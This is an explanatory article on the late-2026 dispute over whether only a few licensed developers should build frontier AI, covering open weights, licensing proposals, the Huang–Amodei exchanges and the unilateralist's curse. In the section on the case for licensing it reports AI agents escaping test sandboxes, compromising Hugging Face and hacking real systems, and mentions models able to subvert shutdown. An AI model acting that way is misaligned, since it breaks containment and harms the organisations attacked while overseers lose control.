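# Should only a few developers build frontier AI? The dispute among AI labs, chipmakers and governments

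## What is being argued over, and who builds frontier AI now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 a handful of companies train the leading ones, and people disagree about whether the field should stay that small. Some hold that the most capable systems are safe only if a few licensed developers build them. Others want development to be open and widely spread. A third group wants the largest developers to be tested but wouldn't limit how many there are.

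Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the dispute in its shortest form in June 2025. At a press briefing in Paris he answered a question about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei, he said, "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", and also thinks AI so expensive that nobody else should build it. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says*, printed the charge together with Anthropic's denial. According to a spokesperson, Amodei has never claimed that only Anthropic can build safe and powerful AI, and has instead argued for a national transparency standard that would cover Anthropic too. (Huang has since lost and regained his post. He resigned on 12 November 2026 and Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026)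 recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.)

Both companies have a financial stake in the dispute. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, and Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, how a company makes money helps predict its position on open models.

### Training, releasing and using a model

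Huang's "it" could mean training a frontier model, releasing its weights, or using the model. A government or company can restrict who may do each of these, and someone can be strict about one and relaxed about the others.

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text and other data, to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's computers, and outsiders send it requests over the internet.

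Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released as an open-weight model in November 2026, but it is too large for a single consumer graphics card. Its 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*. A year earlier, a developer ran Moonshot's one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, which anyone can also download, on two high-end Apple desktop computers at about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, as Willison (2025) noted on his weblog. Running the smaller model at home was therefore more or less possible for people who could afford that equipment.

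Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Outsiders can run and modify these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch.

Open release matters so much in this dispute because nobody can undo it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. It can also decide beforehand who gets access. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and OpenAI restricted the model to security customers it had approved. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, according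 to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

An open-weight developer has to do most of its restricting before the file goes out. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and on one hard internal test of such skills the released model solved 81% of the problems, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. That is a modest reduction, and the figures are Moonshot's own. The company also attached contract terms: a business that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. Terms like these bind firms that a court can reach, and do little about a criminal with a copy. (They often go by the name "licence" as well. Below, a licence always means a government's permission to train or release a model.)

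Distillation lets a developer train a model by using someone else's. The developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes only ordinary access to the strong model, not its weights. The new model can gain a good part of the strong model's skill for much less than the strong model cost. US officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American frontier models, and distillation is one way to do so without stealing files. Any rule that reserves training to a few developers therefore also has to address how customers use those developers' models.

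### Why a field might be small

Huang complains that Amodei considers AI both too scary and too expensive for others to build. These are different reasons why the field might be small. Cost can keep developers out without any rule, while a law can exclude even those who could afford to build it. A government can also choose to have a single project.

Cost is mostly a matter of compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is

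C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters that are active for each token, and D the number of tokens in the training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro activates about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. For a model of that shape, each trillion tokens of training data costs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and a run over 16 trillion tokens (a number chosen only for illustration) would come to about 10²⁵. The formula leaves out later stages, which can be large: Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by putting its earlier model K3 through extensive reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successes. Developers of closed models seldom publish N or D, so most figures for their training compute are outsiders' estimates.

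The cost of building a frontier model is also hard to establish. An unnamed source told CNBC in 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train, but CNBC could not verify the figure. Such figures usually cover only the final training run and leave out failed experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. Microsoft, by contrast, said in January 2025 that it would invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in a single fiscal year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Microsoft's data centres also serve its customers. But a company that wants to stay at the frontier needs experiments and data centres as well as the final run, so $4.6 million is a poor guide to the cost of entry.

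Law already shapes frontier AI development, but so far it regulates chips more than training. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A bill then before Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would make permanent the ban on selling China the most advanced chips and extend it to remote access. A licensing requirement would go further, because both domestic and foreign firms would need permission for the training run itself.

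In a single project, one government or several together would deliberately limit frontier AI to one developer, by doing all frontier training in one place and barring everyone else from it. A project counts as "single" because it excludes other developers, whoever pays for it. Publicly funded projects can also be open. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and then released the weights, data and code, which Mozilla counts as a success for openness.

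If there are only a few frontier developers because chips are expensive, nobody has checked that those developers are careful, and their number may grow again when chips get cheaper. One can also consistently believe that cost will leave only a few frontier developers and oppose any law that would guarantee it.

### What a government could require

Proposals for rules run from making developers publish information to forbidding the work outright.

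| Rule | What it requires | What it lets a government stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers report their safety plans, test results and incidents | Concealment and false statements, but no model |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor checks a developer's conduct against its stated commitments or a legal standard | Breaches that the auditor finds, if the law attaches penalties |
| Pre-release testing | Testers look for dangerous capabilities before release, whoever built the model | The release of a model that fails, if the law includes a power to refuse |
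| Licence | A developer obtains permission before it trains or releases a covered model | Training or release by anyone without permission |
| One public project | All frontier training takes place inside a single programme | Every frontier training run outside the programme |
| Ban | Nobody trains, or nobody releases, models of a given kind | The banned activity altogether, including by the government's own contractors |

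The "ifs" in the table matter a good deal. If the government can test a model but can't refuse its release, testing is close to disclosure, because the government can only make requests based on what it learns. Licensing limits nobody if every applicant gets a licence. A ban can also be narrower than it sounds. One on releasing weights, for example, would still let companies train whatever they liked and sell access to it. Mozilla records that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026, during the argument over open weights, and decided against it.

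Most of these rules also need a minimum threshold of compute, spending, revenue or capability, or they would apply to university students. The advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but nobody can measure it until there is a model to test.

Anthropic's reply to Huang belongs in the table's first row. Huang's charge against Amodei is close to the fifth, except that it involves a private company instead of a public programme. Bills and proposals in Washington at the end of 2026 mostly fall between those two rows. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors, while Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wanted the government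 to have authority to halt deployment of models that carry catastrophic risks. That authority would stop particular models without limiting the number of developers.

### The developers at the front in late 2026

No official list of frontier developers exists, so people rely on indexes that combine many tests. The developers themselves cite the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The index averages nine evaluations, giving a quarter of the weight each to office-type knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The tests are mainly in English and text-based, and the firm acknowledges that the index may not suit every use.

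Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version on 27 October with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in first place. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then passed it by a point, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini. By 17 November, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) appeared, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had come in second. The best model of each developer for which there is a score then looked like this:

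| Developer | Model | Index score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | Closed |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | Closed |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | Closed |
| Meta (US) | Muse Wonder Full | about 50 | Closed |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Open |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | Open |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | Open |

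The scores come from several dates within about a month, during which a small revision of the index moved some of them by a point. The exact order is not very reliable either, because Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting, where it uses the most computation per answer. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

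The leader depends on the measure. Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, had Google in the first three places in the last full week of November, followed by Meta and then Anthropic, with no OpenAI model in the top ten, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Many of the gaps were within the margin of error, and the votes reflect what people like more than what a model can do. Before the November releases, OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra ranked first at 166 on the capability index of the research institute Epoch AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked second at 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the leaders by nearly any measure, and Meta is close behind.

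How far open-weight developers trail the leaders depends heavily on the choice of tests. Their best model was 3 points behind on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index and 12 behind on the new one at its launch. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. The group is also becoming less Chinese. Amazon has released its first open-weight model, and Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron family, according to a CNBC report relayed by UA.News in *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026).

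Whether Chinese or American models lead in usage depends on the measure. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese laboratories' models produced 73% of the tokens in the latest week tracked as of 3 December, and American ones produced 19%. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and cheap models do well in a count of tokens. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that American models had 81% of the market for app downloads in the third quarter of 2026.

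## What the heads of the labs and of Nvidia have said to each other

The accusation that a few lab heads want AI to themselves is older than Huang's quarrel with Amodei. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei of lobbying to control the industry. He argued that if their warnings of catastrophe persuaded governments, a small number of companies would end up controlling AI. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this. He denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it regulates (for instance by keeping out rivals), and he thought the discussion of how to regulate very capable systems should start well before anyone had built one. Meta was then giving away the weights of its best models, but its leading model in late 2026 is closed.

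LeCun was making claims about both motives and effects. Hassabis could deny the motive, but a rule can shut out small developers even if nobody wants it to. In the exchanges that follow, the speakers repeatedly confuse the two claims.

### From Paris to the "outrageous lie"

Huang made his charge at the VivaTech trade show in June 2025, while answering a question about jobs. Amodei had predicted that AI could wipe out up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He claimed that Amodei thinks only Anthropic should build AI, and he attributed three reasons to him: AI is frightening, it is expensive, and it will put everybody out of work. The third reason, Huang said, "explains why they should be the only company building it".

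Amodei holds weaker versions of these premises. He has said that humanity may lose control of AI, and he expects heavy job losses. But the conclusion is Huang's own. It doesn't follow from the premises, because someone can find a technology frightening, expensive and powerful and still want several firms to build it. Nolan also quotes nothing from Amodei that Huang offered as evidence.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* shows that Anthropic denied the conclusion in the same words to more than one outlet. It didn't respond to Huang's other complaint. He had said that for safe and responsible development, "you do it in the open", and that he didn't want to hear from someone "in a dark room" that it was safe. The transparency standard Anthropic pointed to would have developers tell the public about their models' capabilities and risks, which a company can do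 while keeping the model closed. Huang seems to have wanted outsiders to have access to more than a report.

Amodei himself answered seven weeks later, on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes his summary of the charge against him, which is that he trusts nobody else to build AI safely and so "wants to control the entire industry". He called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he had never said anything like it. He was also angry at being called a doomer, and he called the belief that nobody can build AI safely "intellectually and morally unserious".

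This time he did address openness, calling open source a "red herring" in AI because, he said, large language models are opaque anyway. Nobody can read a file of weights line by line, as a programmer can read source code. His argument is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that publishing weights makes a model understandable, but a weaker one to someone who wants to test or modify the model without the developer's permission.

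Nvidia's response changed the accusation. A spokesperson told Lichtenberg that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation" and would make AI less safe. The "outrageous lie" denial doesn't rebut this charge, because a company could lobby for rules that hurt open-weight rivals without believing that it alone is fit to build AI. Anthropic replied by reaffirming its support for export controls on chips, which reduce Nvidia's sales but don't regulate open-source developers in America. It also repeated that Amodei wanted a transparency standard. Neither company said in that exchange which proposed rule would harm open models, or how.

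Huang has never asked for all models to be open. Jose's *After Jensen Huang's exit, what lies ahead for Nvidia's open-source AI ambitions?* traces this position to an October 2024 podcast, in which Huang said that closed models push the limits of what AI can do, while open ones let companies, researchers and countries build their own systems. In March 2026, on a panel at Nvidia's GTC conference, he said that "proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open", as PC Gamer reported. He has a commercial reason to support both, since the largest closed-model developers are also among Nvidia's largest customers.

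### The letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had alarmed Washington, and some officials were considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Huang argued against this in an interview with Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (22 July 2026). He said there was "zero possibility" of China driving American companies out of the market. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic have no reason to fear open models, because free models introduce more people to AI and many of those people will later pay for a closed service that works better.

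In another part of the interview, Huang called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He said some companies hoped for the government's help "in creating regulations to their advantage". As Axios pointed out, he named no company, so none in particular had to reply, though Anthropic and OpenAI were the obvious candidates. This accusation is weaker than the one he made in Paris, and more plausible, since companies in most industries hope for regulation that helps them.

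On 24 July Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mozilla, the French developer Mistral, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also shared the letter, according to Fortune (2026). Axios credits Huang with leading it, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it.

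OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on the first day. OpenAI had signed by 26 July, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026), and Google signed the same weekend. Anthropic was then the only frontier lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Microsoft's later copy lists 273, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

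The letter's text hardly changed between the two copies, so Google and OpenAI signed a warning about "a small number of closed models" that would leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Their own best models were closed then and still are. The letter doesn't commit any signatory to release anything, and it doesn't mention licences or government testing, so a company could sign it and still support mandatory tests. I therefore think the long list of signatories is good evidence that the industry opposed a ban on open weights, but rather poor evidence on who should be allowed to build frontier models.

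Amodei replied on 27 July with a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would do nothing about his two worries. These were powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian governments and misuse by people who are unlikely to be running a legitimate US business. He wanted chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

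Amodei said he agreed with much of the letter, but he did not accept that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" or that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". The signatories had made more careful claims, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. They also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can take a released model back. Amodei was therefore disputing a somewhat stronger claim than the letter made, and the two texts differ less than either side's supporters suggested at the time.

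At the end of the post, Amodei says that Anthropic does not advocate a ban on open-weight models "as a category". He thinks tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and that the question shouldn't "be decided in advance". But if a government requires tests and can refuse release to a model that fails, a refusal amounts to a ban on that model. Open-weight developers may find the tests harder to pass because they can't withdraw a released model or monitor its users. Amodei doesn't say in the post what should happen to an open model that fails, or who would decide.

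A day later, in a separate statement, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had signed the earlier text supporting open weights as a company. Supporting open weights doesn't contradict wanting to be able to slow development, but dividing the industry into an open camp and a cautious camp would put OpenAI in both.

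### Baker, Amodei and Sacks in August

In mid-August the investor Gavin Baker repeated a secondhand remark of Amodei's on *All-In*, a podcast whose hosts include David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI. Baker said "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Baker presented the remark as part of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who gets access to extremely powerful AI. Sacks called it "hubristic" and repeated his view that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture by frightening the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet.

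Baker's claim differs from Huang's. Huang said that Amodei thinks only Anthropic *should* build AI. The remark that Baker passed on is a forecast, and a much wilder one, because it concerns every private company in the world and not just AI developers. A person could make such a forecast with pride or with dread, or as a joke. Without the sentences around it there is no telling which, and Baker hadn't heard it himself. Kahn's account gives no names for the people who told him, and no date or occasion. (Baker runs Atreides Management, an investment firm that is on the later list of signatories to the July letter, so he wasn't a neutral party either.)

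Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense" on X. Amodei, who rarely posts there, then wrote a long reply, most of which was not about the claim.

He began with regulation, writing that Silicon Valley libertarians such as Baker tend to think all regulation slows technology down and ends in regulatory capture, while people "outside of this bubble" see it as a limit on corporate power that benefits ordinary people. He considered both views too simple, since "it's complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". As evidence, he pointed out that many of the rules it had favoured exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, or apply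 only to cutting-edge models.

This responds to LeCun's old point about effects better than another denial of bad motives would have, because anyone can check whether a bill contains the exemption. But the exemption helps startups only while they are small. A company that has just grown past the threshold has to meet the same requirements as Anthropic with a fraction of the staff. Sacks should be worried about roughly that kind of company, although Kahn doesn't report him making such a detailed argument.

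Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and serving powerful models takes so much compute. But he insisted that this is very different from saying that only one or a few companies will exist. He thought open models were only a partial remedy, because they need compute too. He said he wanted "rules of the road" that "leave room for open-weights models" and deal with their specific risks.

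Baker had also blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's hostility to AI and for some of the opposition to new data centres. Amodei attributed that hostility to "a crisis of trust" and said a cheerful marketing campaign wouldn't fix it. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

Sacks then pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed the remark Baker attributed to him. According to Kahn's account, this is correct, since de Marigny denied the remark and Amodei did not mention it. But Amodei did reject its content when he distinguished concentrated economic power from a world of one or a few companies, and a year earlier he had emphatically denied the milder charge. He may have thought his spokeswoman had dealt with the remark, or he may have once said something that sounded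 like it and not wanted to discuss the wording. Either would explain his silence, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

In his other reply, which became the best-known line of the exchange, Sacks wrote that Amodei "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". He said that any regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driving licences. He argued that developers would have to wait for their models to be tested and approved, and that China would not accept the same constraints.

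Axios reports that Anthropic has proposed the agency Sacks mentions, a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, modelled on the one for American aviation. But Sacks is only partly right about what Amodei believes. Amodei is content for anyone to distribute models without dangerous capabilities, and he wants tests to find out which models those are. "Too powerful to distribute" would probably be a fair summary of his view of a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Sacks doesn't say in that line whether he would want such a model distributed. "Centralize" is also unclear, because a government can require a test of every model and leave fifty companies training them, or let one company do all the training without any tests. Kahn, who sympathizes with Amodei here, calls Sacks's choice a false dichotomy, and I think he is right on this point.

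### Whether Amodei ever said it

Neither Amodei's July post nor his August reply, as Kahn reports it, contains anything like the claim that only Anthropic should build AI. In both he assumes that other developers will go on building, including open-weight ones, and he asks for rules that would bind Anthropic too. But he wrote both after Huang had made the charge and had good reason to choose his words carefully, so his earlier writing is better evidence. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, he warns against seeing AI companies as unilaterally shaping the world, and complains about AI leaders who talk as if it were their mission to bring the future about single-handedly. Someone who wanted Anthropic alone to build AI would be unlikely to write that. Amodei may have said otherwise in private, and Baker's informants may have heard him, but on the public record Huang's sentence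 is a caricature of his position.

Huang's charge does resemble something Amodei believes. Amodei wants to keep Chinese developers away from the frontier. In the July post he argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, so the United States shouldn't sell them. He also wants to stop the distillation that lets Chinese laboratories come within a few months of the American frontier. If "they" in "only they should do it" meant American companies and their allies, much of Huang's charge would be correct. Amodei would say that he is excluding an authoritarian government and that the number of companies is irrelevant, but researchers at Chinese companies such as Moonshot would still be denied chips.

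The charge of regulatory capture is harder to check against Amodei's writings, because it concerns what the rules would do once they exist. He could be entirely sincere and still propose a rule that turns out to benefit his own company. Most of the argument has been about his sincerity, but settling that question wouldn't help a legislator decide which bill to vote for.

### Huang's fall and return

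Amodei's September essay on slowing the frontier shifted the argument to the pace of development, but Huang continued to criticize closed systems. In October, while promoting an open-source security platform for AI agents, he mocked the idea that anyone could rely on an opaque system that an opaque company had locked inside an opaque box. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋离开英伟达* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times article about what Huang's departure from Nvidia would mean, reports the remark.

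The departure had nothing to do with open models. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, with whom he had a close relationship, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that buys Nvidia's chips and that was already facing allegations of helping to get restricted ones to China. (The two Huangs are not related.) Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November. On 12 November, after a report of a second affair, with an Nvidia executive, he resigned as chief executive and left the board. Nvidia appointed its finance chief, Colette Kress, in the interim and said it would look for a permanent successor. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had done so, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors,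 as Lau and colleagues recount.

For those eleven days, people in the industry had to consider what the movement for open models would be without Huang. The Financial Times thought the movement had lost its most vocal and influential supporter in the United States. The excerpt in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a venture capitalist who had invested alongside Nvidia and expected "a much more concentrated world of model providers". A senior figure at an AI company called Huang "an enemy of the frontier labs", because he wants models to become a cheap commodity and Nvidia to keep the best position in the chain. Another, at an AI lab, expected computing power to shift towards the leading labs and the largest cloud companies. All three spoke anonymously, and some had money at stake. They thought the field might shrink because one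 rich company would stop paying for alternatives, not because of a law.

Four deals were in doubt: investments in Thinking Machines Lab and Groq, a possible partnership with Reflection AI, and the purchase of Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply-chain deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". (The Hugging Face deal is an awkward item on a list of things done for openness, since it would give the leading chipmaker one of the main sites from which people download open models. The Justice Department had opened a competition inquiry into it, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*.)

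In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, written two days after the resignation, Lambert (2026) called it "a major setback" for open models in the United States. Nathan Lambert follows open models closely in his newsletter Interconnects AI, which is on the later list of signatories to the July letter. He thought Nvidia would still have a financial reason to support open models, since they help it avoid depending on a few big customers who might design their own chips. But he expected the money to dry up while the company dealt with its crisis, and he feared "sloppy regulation" by the states, with no one as influential as Huang to argue against it.

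Others were less worried. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, promised to keep fighting for open-source AI "harder than ever". His co-founder Thomas Wolf said that open models would be finished if they had only one supporter, but that millions of developers support them, many at Nvidia. Both men had a large sale to Nvidia pending. There is some independent reason to think they were right, though. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, which did not depend on Huang's money for their position. Lambert also quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel on why nobody in America had spent a few billion dollars to outdo them: "It's not money, it's talent". If so, Huang's absence didn't create the problem and his return doesn't solve it. In any case, eleven days was too short to test anyone's forecast.

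Within two weeks, on 1 December, Huang was back before Congress for a closed-door interview with leaders of two House committees. In his written statement, he said that every American should be free to build with AI, and that this freedom should not be "limited to a handful of companies". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* takes the "handful" to mean OpenAI and Anthropic. Huang also wrote that both open and closed models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards".

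In that last phrase, Huang supported evaluating both open and closed models, as Amodei had in July when he asked for tests of all sufficiently capable ones. But Huang did not use the word "mandatory". A developer that evaluates its own model and publishes the weights whatever the result would satisfy Huang's sentence but fail Amodei's standard. Huang may have meant more, but the coverage of his statement includes nothing about who would do the evaluating or what would follow from a bad result.

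Two days later he testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee, and his opening statement was largely similar to the first (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said in his opening remarks that the AI race was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The senators instead asked about smuggled chips and about Alice Huang. Huang said that he had not believed she was a spy and that Nvidia had complied with export law. He also acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia's chips had been smuggled into China, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (Associated Press, *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling*, 2026).

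Amodei had complained of "rampant smuggling" in his July post, and the two men now agree that smuggling occurs, though not on its scale. Huang's admission, made to senators who had threatened to subpoena his board, is probably the clearest concession in the dispute. It is uncertain how long he will continue to speak for Nvidia. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said after the hearing that lawmakers were "raising questions about the durability of his reinstatement", according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*.

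## The case for a few licensed developers

Amodei denies wanting to be the only builder of AI, but others argue that frontier development should belong to a few developers with government permission, or to a single public project. They reason that some AI models could cause mass harm, that one careless developer is enough to cause it, and that some mistakes would be irreversible. They add that a regulator can inspect five sites thoroughly, but not five hundred. They conclude that a government should decide who may train the most capable models, and admit no more developers than it can watch.

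### What the argument assumes

Supporters use "mass harm" to mean something far worse than fraud or short-lived trouble at a bank. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a licensing bill in September 2026, told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The argument requires only a real chance that some model near the frontier will be that dangerous, even if today's models and most future ones aren't, and that its developer won't find out in time. Anyone who thinks that chance is negligible will reject the argument.

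Releasing a dangerous model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible mistake. But thieves can copy a closed model's weights too, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) can do damage before anyone stops it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists several incidents involving agents. OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face. Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations during outside evaluations, and a Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

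Sanders's office cites these incidents as reasons for his bill, and they do suggest that checks should start before release. They are also a problem for anyone who wants to leave AI to a few careful firms, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would be among the companies most likely to get licences.

Sanders wants officials to monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. Few people outside the labs know how to do that. Still, nothing fixes the limit at five. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations inspectors at more than fifty power plants. A regulator with as many competent AI inspectors could monitor several dozen developers, more than are at the frontier now.

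### The unilateralist's curse

Fifty well-meaning developers can be more dangerous than five. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain the general reason in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

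In their model, each member of a group estimates, with some error, whether an action would do more good than harm, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens if just one person overestimates its value enough to act, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

Let p be the probability that one developer makes the mistake, for instance by releasing a dangerous model that it wrongly believes to be safe, and let n be the number of developers in a position to make it. Each avoids the mistake with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one makes it is

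1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, this comes to about 10% for 5 developers and 64% for 50. The 2% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure.

Errors are independent if one developer's mistake doesn't change the chance that another will make one. Real developers' errors aren't independent, because developers hire from one another, read the same research and use many of the same tests, so a danger that one overlooks may well escape the others. If their errors were perfectly correlated, either every developer would make the mistake or none would, and the risk would be 2% however many there were. The real risk is probably between that and the figure for independent errors.

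| Assumption | 5 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% each, independent errors | 10% | 64% |
| 1% chance of a mistake that all would share, plus a separate 1% for each | 6% | 40% |
| 2% each, perfectly correlated errors | 2% | 2% |
| 0.2% each, independent errors | 1% | 10% |

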